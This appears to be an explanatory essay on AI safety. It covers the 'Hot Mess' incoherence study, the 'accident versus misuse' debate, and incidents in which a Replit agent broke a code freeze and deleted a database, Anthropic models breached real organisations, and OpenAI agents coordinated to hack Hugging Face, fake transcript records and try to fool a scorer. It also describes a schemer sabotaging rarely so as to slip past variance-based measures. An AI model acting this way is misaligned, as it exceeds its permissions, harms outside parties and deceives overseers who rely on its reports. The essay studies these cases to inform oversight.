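An agent pursuing a wrong goal ought to fail in the same direction each time, whereas a merely unreliable agent would fail in all sorts of ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common as models grow more capable and tasks get harder. They repeated each question or task, usually at least 30 times, and split the errors in two:

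$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model picks the same wrong option in all 30 attempts, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average and leave only scatter. Because it is a proportion, a model can make fewer errors overall and still become more incoherent.

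They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about attitudes relevant to AI risk. For the software tasks, they recorded which automated tests each repair passed.

In every task and frontier model they measured, errors were more incoherent when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so to control for difficulty they also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

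Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance. They took this to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

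With 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaging up to 32 answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this remedy, because it can't repeat an action such as draining a reservoir and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. A blog post accompanying the paper gave the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The researchers made an exception for badly chosen training objectives, because they worried that the resulting errors would come to dominate as models improve. They believed their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind.

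An industrial accident in their sense isn't the same as reckless misalignment. An agent that ignores the town's water supply in every run makes a consistent error, so its error is all bias. The same is true of an agent that opens the gate every time because its sensor is stuck, although that is an honest mistake. The measure separates consistent failures from inconsistent ones, and both alignment failures and honest mistakes can be either.

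### Objections to the hot-mess result

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, made a similar complaint about the toy networks. The small ones had a large bias because they couldn't follow the right path, which is little evidence about a system that can follow it but tends not to. He also argued that the word "incoherence" is misleading. If a model's variance were 0.001 and its bias 0.000001, nearly all its error would count as incoherent, but he didn't see why that would mean it won't coherently pursue goals against his interests. And a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

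He also thought the paper emphasised its results selectively. In most of the experiments that varied model size, coherence stayed the same or improved with size. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, incoherence fell as size increased in four of five groups of questions.

The research team conceded part of this in the comments on RobertM's post. In one reply, it called the word "coherence" confusing, offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. In another, it apologised for a hasty blog post, which it then revised, but defended the paper itself. It said that the link between task length and incoherence was extremely robust and that greater intelligence had not consistently reduced incoherence. It also said that a small bias would be reassuring, because wrong goals would then differ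 between copies of a model and from one moment to the next.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a separate objection to the comparison between shorter and longer answers to the same question. It points out that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the extra scatter could come from the questions and not from the models. The correlation would still hold, but its cause would be uncertain. The models also date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

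RobertM also objected that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. The team answered that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would show up as bias. That holds only if the schemer acts consistently. Suppose an agent sabotages its work in 1 run out of 100, and each run scores 1 for sabotage and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.01, so the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. By the squared-error version of the measure, 99% of the error is incoherent, whether the sabotage was a random slip or a deliberate policy of acting rarely.

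Current models may not be good at taking an action at a low, random rate. Anthropic instructed several models to take a particular action in a coding task 1% of the time, which meant about 40 times in the 4,000 attempts in each setting. Mythos Preview never took the action when it had to devise its own source of randomness. It took it twice when the prompt included a random identifier, and 18 times when it was given a suggested method. A model could still act rarely by waiting for a particular kind of opportunity, which requires no randomness.

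### Telling them apart by running the case again

Behaviour alone doesn't show misalignment, since confusion can produce the same action. *Model Incrimination* (2026) therefore starts an investigation by listing possible causes. Its title is its term for finding out whether malign intent lies behind an action. The reruns below test the three causes that matter here, and each rerun changes one more thing.

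| What the investigator reruns | If the harm stops or becomes rare | If the harm continues |
|---|---|---|
| The same situation, many times | Unreliable skill, or an aim the agent acts on only occasionally | A stable false belief, a lasting lack of skill, or a disposition |
| The situation with the false belief corrected | A false belief caused it | Lack of skill or a disposition |
| The same, with a safe method ready to use | Lack of skill caused it | A disposition |
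| The same, with an explicit ban on the harm | The agent had ignored a common-sense limit but respects a stated one | The agent ignores stated limits as well |

The correction works best if it reaches the agent the same way the original error did. For version D, the investigator should make the sensor report the true water level. Writing "the reservoir is nearly full, be careful" in the instructions instead would add a warning, which might stop even an indifferent agent. If the agent consistently closes the gate when the sensor is right, the flood was an honest mistake. The investigator should also confirm that the agent read the new value before treating continued harm as evidence against the agent.

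A model can be mistaken about its whole situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often treated test environments as puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or as simulations without consequences. Correcting such a belief means convincing the model that the consequences are real, which is difficult inside a simulation. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (August 2026) instead proposes telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will closely monitor its progress. If the model sincerely believes the attack is part of the exercise, this should make little difference to how often it attacks. A sharp drop in attacks would suggest that it knew its developer would object.

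To test the agent that didn't check, the investigator can plant two faulty readings, each easy to verify against a second sensor. One error would raise the cooling bill and the other would endanger the town. An agent that verifies neither is careless in general, possibly because it lacks skill. If it regularly verifies only the reading that affects the bill, it is able to check but doesn't when the town is at risk. That is an alignment failure, and a better sensor would hide it without fixing it.

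These tests may still leave the question open. *Why did my model do that* studied two models' behaviour in a test environment and first concluded that they were confused about what the user wanted. One of the researchers later stood by that claim for DeepSeek's R1 but withdrew the firm wording for OpenAI's o3, saying that confusion fitted all the evidence so far, which was far from conclusive. When the cause remains unclear, the operator can fix the sensor and improve the instructions with little effort, but shouldn't restore the agent's control of the gates by assuming the mistake was honest.

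## Is "accident" the right word?

In version D of the cooling case, the agent misreads a sensor and floods a district. Writers on AI safety would usually call this an accident. Many would say the same of version C, in which the agent takes over the town's water utility, as long as the company never wanted this to happen. In this field, "accident" usually means that people did not intend the outcome, regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

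### How unintended harm became "accident risk"

The usage owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of an AI system. They noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean reducing this risk, and they listed abuse, in which people use AI to attack or harm others, as a separate topic.

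They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong:

- The designer sets the wrong objective. Side effects belong here, and so does reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.
- The designer knows the right objective but can't afford to check the agent against it often enough.
- The objective is right, but the agent learns from poor data or does something dangerous while learning.

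One example of reward hacking is a cleaning robot that hides when people are around so that they can't tell it about new messes. Amodei and colleagues count this as an accident because the designer didn't want the robot to hide, even though the robot hides on purpose. They also counted a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective, although they preferred to work on more practical cases. A strategic takeover would therefore be an accident in their sense.

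"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes accidents as "harmful and unexpected results". "Unexpected" is narrower than "unintended", because a designer can expect a harm without wanting it. Much of the later criticism is about such cases.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) credits the paper with helping to set the field's early technical agenda, and finds similar definitions at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and on Wikipedia. By 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe surveyed the debate in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, dividing risks into misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach. They thought both categories drew attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They wanted analysts to add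 a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

Structural harm can happen without a malfunction. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this contributed to the war, although the railways worked as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

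Their other main example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the woman early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that over-sensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. "Accident" is accurate because nobody wanted the death, but the word alone doesn't tell a reader that engineers had disabled the emergency braking.

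### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that neither word describes how an existential catastrophe would probably come about. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the effect, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He wrote that almost nobody wants that, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He thinks any technology that can do significant harm to outsiders gets deployed negligently unless regulation prevents it. He expects the same of AI, so the resulting disaster would be unintended but foreseeable.

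He later explained that he objected mainly to using the two words as if together they covered every case. But he also wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident". By that standard, the drought in version A was not an accident if the company left the agent running despite knowing that the town drank from the reservoir, regardless of what the agent knew.

Several people who replied to the post defended the word. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, said that newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI killing everyone involve somebody who wants that to happen, so he needs a term for the case where nobody does. He also pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents. The US presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought that "structural" was more likely to excuse people,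 because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, even though competition pushes them to be less careful.

One reply suggested "gross negligence" or "recklessness" instead of "accident". Rob Bensinger answered that researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" will notice that they don't feel reckless at work and conclude that the warning is for someone else. "Recklessness" is also confusing because Anthropic now uses it to describe how models behave. Either a company or its agent can be reckless when the other is not, so writers who use the word have to say which one they mean.

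Part of this dispute is about what "accident" connotes, which varies between readers. Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists are moving away from the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame, but Byrnes didn't read it that way. Krueger's claim that negligence and competition are the most likely causes of catastrophe is more substantial, and changing the vocabulary wouldn't settle it.

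### Sorting by who is accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to whole societies according to who created the AI and what they expected, which avoids the choice between accident and misuse.

| Type | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable for the technology |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect a major impact on society |
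| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major impact but no substantial risk |
| 4. Willful indifference | They anticipated harm, did not intend it and went ahead |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Creators who do not act for a state intend harm |
| 6. State weaponization | Creators acting for a state intend harm |

An unintended harm could belong to any of the first four types. The "flash crash" of 2010 is an example of diffused responsibility. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, though people reversed the damage.

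Willful indifference comes closest to what Krueger had in mind. In Critch and Russell's fictional example, a company's automated testing system learns to attract users by getting them to create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can interpret the system.

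The same questions apply to the smaller cooling case. If the company thought its agent would affect nobody outside the building, the drought counts as "bigger than expected." If an employee warned that the town depended on the reservoir and managers ignored the warning to save money, it counts as "willful indifference." The agent does the same thing in both cases. The type also wouldn't change if the agent took over the utility instead, as long as the company's expectations were the same. Critch and Russell's types therefore can't separate reckless misalignment from strategic takeover. They are useful for their intended purpose of deciding whom to regulate and what kind of rule might work.

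They also depend on knowing what the creators expected. After a disaster, any company has a reason to say it was surprised, so an investigator needs internal warnings, test results and meeting records from before the event.

### Failures of organisations and designs

An older tradition puts even less weight on intentions. The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to Three Mile Island, predicted catastrophic failures in hazardous systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next. Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) recounts that other researchers responded by studying organisations that run dangerous technology and avoid accidents. Perrow didn't think every disaster was a normal accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*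 (2020) notes that he attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Chernobyl explosion to serious managerial failures that were not inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that applying his theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions involved.

The engineer Nancy Leveson is a pioneer of system safety, the discipline of finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, including its operators and managers. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. Three of them are that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, that operator error is a product of the operator's work environment, and that blame gets in the way of understanding what went wrong.

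These lessons change how version D looks. The agent made an honest mistake, but that doesn't excuse designing a system in which one misread sensor could flood a district. Boeing's 737 MAX had the same weakness. Its flight software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor gave faulty readings, the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared the 2016 categories with real failures and found that technical faults explained only part of what happened. In the Uber case, managers could review recordings of their test drivers but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, which is the kind of off switch safety researchers ask for, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found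 that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Raji and Dobbe argue that these companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where everyone should have expected failures.

The phrase "unintended harm" has a similar problem. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticised that year's *International AI Safety Report* for stressing that malfunctions can be dangerous even when users mean no harm. He said the report left unclear whose intentions and responsibilities mattered. Users may be unable to foresee a malfunction, but developers can foresee it once that type of malfunction is known.

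An organisation can also stop noticing a danger without anyone deciding to ignore it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Those who approved *Challenger*'s final launch believed it was safe.

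Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies are drifting in the same way. Commercial competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each release without a catastrophe seems to confirm that the testing was adequate. The companies also write and enforce most of the safety policies meant to restrain them. This argument from analogy is plausible. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters with unusually full records, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

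Safety engineering suits reckless misalignment well, since a limit on water use stops an indifferent agent much as a backup valve contains the failure of the first valve. An agent attempting a takeover would look for gaps in the safeguards, so Leveson's methods help against it only if engineers count its attempts to get around controls among the hazards.

### What can be said for the word

The system-safety writers object more to how AI researchers think about accidents than to the word. Leveson uses it to define a hazard, which is a condition that, in the worst circumstances, will lead to an accident. In aviation, "accident" is the ordinary term for a crash, and investigators use it while looking for everything that went wrong. Using the word for AI connects the subject to a profession with decades of experience in preventing harm from automated systems.

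Calling a failure an "accident" also doesn't assume that the machine was malicious. Engineers can correct a bad objective or improve the training data without first deciding what the system "wanted".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the comparison with ordinary technology furthest in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat accidents and misalignment as separate risks, and give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where market incentives fall short. They regard catastrophic misalignment as much more speculative. In their view, an AI that took commands too literally would fail in unimportant jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

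That is a good reply to the simplest version of the paperclip story. It is weaker against an agent that behaves well until it has enough control, because such an agent would pass the early tests. It also depends on the tests being harmless, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

### The same argument in 2026

The attack restarted the argument about causes, this time over a real event. The economist Daron Acemoglu writes in Social Europe that the AI is most commonly seen as a supercar with a mind of its own that wants to take the wheel. He thinks it is more like a car with an impressive engine and faulty steering and brakes. In his account, developers train models to score well on narrow measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark results, and the models learn to cheat, hide what they do and give wrong answers with too much confidence.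 He suspects that each new round of training adjusts the whole model for a specific task and distorts its general behaviour, but says nobody can know this for sure. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to narrow fields such as legal work.

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal agree about training but put more weight on security. They have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, and say they have no special expertise in AI. They argue that the agents learned hacking tactics in training, which rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing and a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off its usual commercial safeguards. The writers compare this to a test flight, which pushes a prototype to extremes to find out where it fails. Hanania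 (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, similarly compares it to testing cars with the seatbelts and airbags removed. He agrees there are reasons for concern but finds some of the coverage too alarmist.

These comparisons justify testing models without safeguards, but they don't cover a test that harms someone outside it. If a prototype aircraft left the test range and hit a building, investigators would ask why the aircraft flew there as well as asking about the fence around the range. Worrying behaviour has also appeared outside tests. Anthropic saw it, mostly in early versions of Mythos Preview, when employees used the model for ordinary work.

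The Breakthrough Journal article also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. The ambiguity is real, since a developer and a user can want different things. But it doesn't arise in the Hugging Face case, because neither OpenAI nor any outside user had asked for the break-in.

If misalignment includes unintended dispositions, Acemoglu's diagnosis is itself a claim about misalignment. He quotes written reasoning in which an agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure exceeded the intended scope, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Broken brakes are a poor comparison, because the agent had information about the limit and went ahead. The behaviour is closer to what Anthropic, in a passage Acemoglu also quotes, called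 "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

So the explanations from training, security and misalignment are mostly compatible. Narrow training targets may explain how the agents learned to ignore limits, and weak security explains how this could harm another company. The disagreement is over whether the agents also wanted control for some further purpose. Evidence of bad training or a poorly secured test environment doesn't settle that, because an agent that wanted power would also need an opening.

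### When to write "accident"

The answer partly depends on the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses a much narrower one than Amodei and colleagues. It reserves "accident" for harm that people or AI systems cause without realising the consequences, despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices. It treats an AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent as misaligned. The table applies three uses of the word to the cooling case, assuming that the company wanted none of the harm.

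| | Version A: the agent drains the reservoir | Version C: the agent takes over the utility | Version D: the agent misreads a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Accident only if the agent didn't realise what it was doing to the town and the company took reasonable care | Misalignment | Accident if the company took reasonable care |
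| Krueger | Not an accident if the company should have seen it coming | The same | The same |

"Accident" is a reasonable word for a particular event that the people responsible didn't want, but a poor name for a cause or a threat model, because its most influential sense covers both reckless misalignment and strategic takeover. If someone knew about the danger and carried on, the word is also misleading, at least to readers who understand it as Krueger does.

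A writer can avoid most of the trouble by reporting separately what the agent was doing and what the people around it knew. "An AI accident left the town without water" could describe versions A or C. It would be better to write that the agent drained the reservoir to cut a cooling bill, and that managers had been told the town had no other supply. Readers can then see that the agent acted recklessly and the company was willfully indifferent, and can ask what pressure the managers were under.

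As a description of a whole class of risks, "unintended by the developers" is clearer than "accidental". Krueger thought "unintentional" would be better in most cases. "Unintended by the developers" still covers an AI takeover that no developer wanted, so a writer also has to say whether the agents were seeking control.

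## Three incidents of 2025 and 2026 classified

Whether an agent was seeking control is harder to judge in a real incident than in an invented case about a reservoir, because the log may be incomplete and the company that holds it has a reputation to protect. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much can be concluded from public evidence.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent said it had "panicked" after its database queries returned empty results. It also told him that he couldn't get the data back,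 but he restored it. Earlier in the project, the agent had invented records for thousands of fictional people.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

Losing the records didn't help the agent build the application, so the harm wasn't a means to that goal. If the agent's explanation is right, it was trying to fix a database it thought was empty or broken, and it destroyed the contents in the process. It gained no resources. It also gained no new access, because Replit's product already let it change the live database and the freeze was only an instruction. The incident was therefore not task-scoped escalation.

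The empty results are the evidence for an honest mistake, since an agent that believes a database is empty doesn't expect to lose anything by rebuilding it. But the freeze applied whether or not the database was empty, so the agent would have broken it even if that belief had been true. The loss may therefore have been a mistake, but breaking the freeze was not, unless the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from. That can happen in long sessions because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

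The agent's talk of panic is weak evidence of why it acted. On the public evidence, the deletion was a reckless action that probably involved a false belief, and the harm was far below catastrophe. Replit could remove most of the doubt by checking whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's input when it ran the command. If it was, reruns from that point could show whether the agent ignores freezes in general or only when it thinks nothing would be lost.

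### Anthropic's tests reach real organisations

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that month, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the tests went back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Such tests give a model a practice target to break into, but Anthropic had misconfigured these tests, so the models reached real systems. Some of the models mistook the real systems for part of the simulation.

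The models were assigned to break into a practice target and had permission to attack nobody else. The break-ins were a means to their goal, but the harm to the organisations was a side effect, because the practice target would have served the models just as well. Although access to other people's systems is useful for many purposes, Anthropic found that the models were working on the assigned exercises throughout.

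Whether the break-ins were honest mistakes depends on what each model believed. A model that mistook an organisation for a simulated target thought it had permission for everything it did. Unlike Replit's agent, it would have done nothing wrong if its belief had been true. If a model saw good evidence that the target was real and carried on, it was reckless. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, which is what their developers would have wanted. A single label for all the break-ins would hide these differences.

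The hardest runs to judge are the ones where a model had mixed evidence about whether its targets were real. Models train largely in simulated environments, so they have some reason to expect another one. A model that has learned to assume that nothing is real might always fall under the Model Penal Code's exception for people who actually believe a fact to be false. Each break-in would then be an honest mistake, but the habit behind them would be dangerous. Anthropic could test for the habit by rerunning the exercises against sealed copies of the targets and adding progressively clearer signs that they belonged to real companies. A model that was honestly mistaken should stop once the signs are clear.

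### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face also began in a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program and names a flaw in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the named flaw can't be used to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved before the incident.

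From July 7, 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or each other. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. They reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

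On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a service that all the agents used to download software. Other agents found the note and replied, and the agents began using the service as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

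Within an hour of the first message, one agent had suggested a way to work out any task's flag without attacking anything, and another soon confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted these flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the named flaw. Hundreds of agents spent the next days looking for a way around this check. Some tried to swap their target program for an easier one, and others tried to fake the record of their actions or interfere with the scorer.

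The attack grew out of this work. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. On July 11 the agents broke into the company's servers, hoping to find data from other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part overall. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

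Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own models until July 20.

The agents worked hard to defeat a transcript check that did not exist. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the flags from the first night would have passed.

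### What the investigators concluded about motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since they already had the answers. Early accounts such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* had assumed that the agents wanted the answer key. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to tag the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

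| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When the analysis was limited to one main reason per agent, that reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they warn that the two reasons were often hard to separate. The tagging agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The result is good evidence that nearly every agent was thinking about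 the scorer, but weaker evidence about what else they wanted.

Many agents also put the group ahead of their own tasks. Some set up devices that would send information about the scorer to the board after they had submitted an answer, when the information could no longer help them. Others disabled their own target programs as an experiment, which almost guaranteed failure if the experiment didn't work. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to take part.

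The agents often gave up little by making these sacrifices. An agent that had seen its flag by the forbidden route believed the scorer would fail it whatever it did next, and the agents called this being "poisoned". One poisoned agent that still had a large budget was reluctant, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had invented the reporting devices withdrew from a riskier version because it thought the risk to its own result was too great.

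The agents generally knew they were out of bounds. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. The investigators found one agent that refused to join because the activity was malicious, and another that kept its stolen access but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

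At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contain faked records of commands. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the reasoning they saw behind them was always about fooling the scorer. Agents also dodged automated security checks but rarely discussed hiding from people. A few did mislead people at Hugging Face, for instance by giving harmful files harmless descriptions.

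The evidence has gaps. OpenAI set the dates in scope, agreed on the questions with the investigators and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. They couldn't run the research model themselves. Their assignment also left out whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, the question that matters most for telling the two threat models apart.

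### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It names four contributing patterns: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from one another. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

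OpenAI traces much of this to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. This was task-scoped escalation, and the reward made it more likely to recur. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained the model to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread to settings without the tool.

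The behaviour described in OpenAI's blog post goes beyond what the word "byproduct" suggests. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents declined to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

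OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the scorer. This difference is small because most agents mentioned both. The two accounts disagree more seriously about records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the investigators found faked entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read logs other than those transcripts.

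OpenAI's later tests suggest that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and standing instructions it uses for customers. OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On June 27, for example, responders traced suspicious activity to agents using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the incident leaders hadn't understood what the board meant.

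### Three readings of the attack

Score-seeking is the motive to get a high score from whatever grades the current task, regardless of instructions or side effects, whereas reward hacking is a behavior. Score-seeking also differs from trying to finish the task. An agent that cared about the task would have reported that the named flaw led nowhere, but these agents often knew this and kept looking for a way to pass.

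A pure score-seeker has no aim that lasts beyond the grading, so it isn't a schemer. It would try to fool the grader and care little about what people find out later, which describes most of the deception in this incident. It would also do nothing for others that can't improve its own score, but these agents shared discoveries freely, and the investigators saw little sign of free-riding. Part of the reason is that poisoned agents had little to lose, and training in teamwork probably explains some of the rest. But wanting a high score doesn't fully explain why agents gave up their own chances of getting one.

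The attack also looks like instrumental behaviour. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted a description of it as a "textbook-perfect example of an AI pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways". The agents gathered credentials, computing power and administrator rights because these might help later, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Bostrom also predicted that survival would be a convergent goal, but a number of agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs.

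Treating the group as the agent would remove this difficulty, since the group kept its notes, passed work to successors and grew more capable while its members came and went. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, leans this way in Import AI (2026), worrying about cooperation that lets agents "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". But the group was often disorganised and behaved more like a crowd with a shared problem than like one planner. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and acted on guesses about who was in charge.

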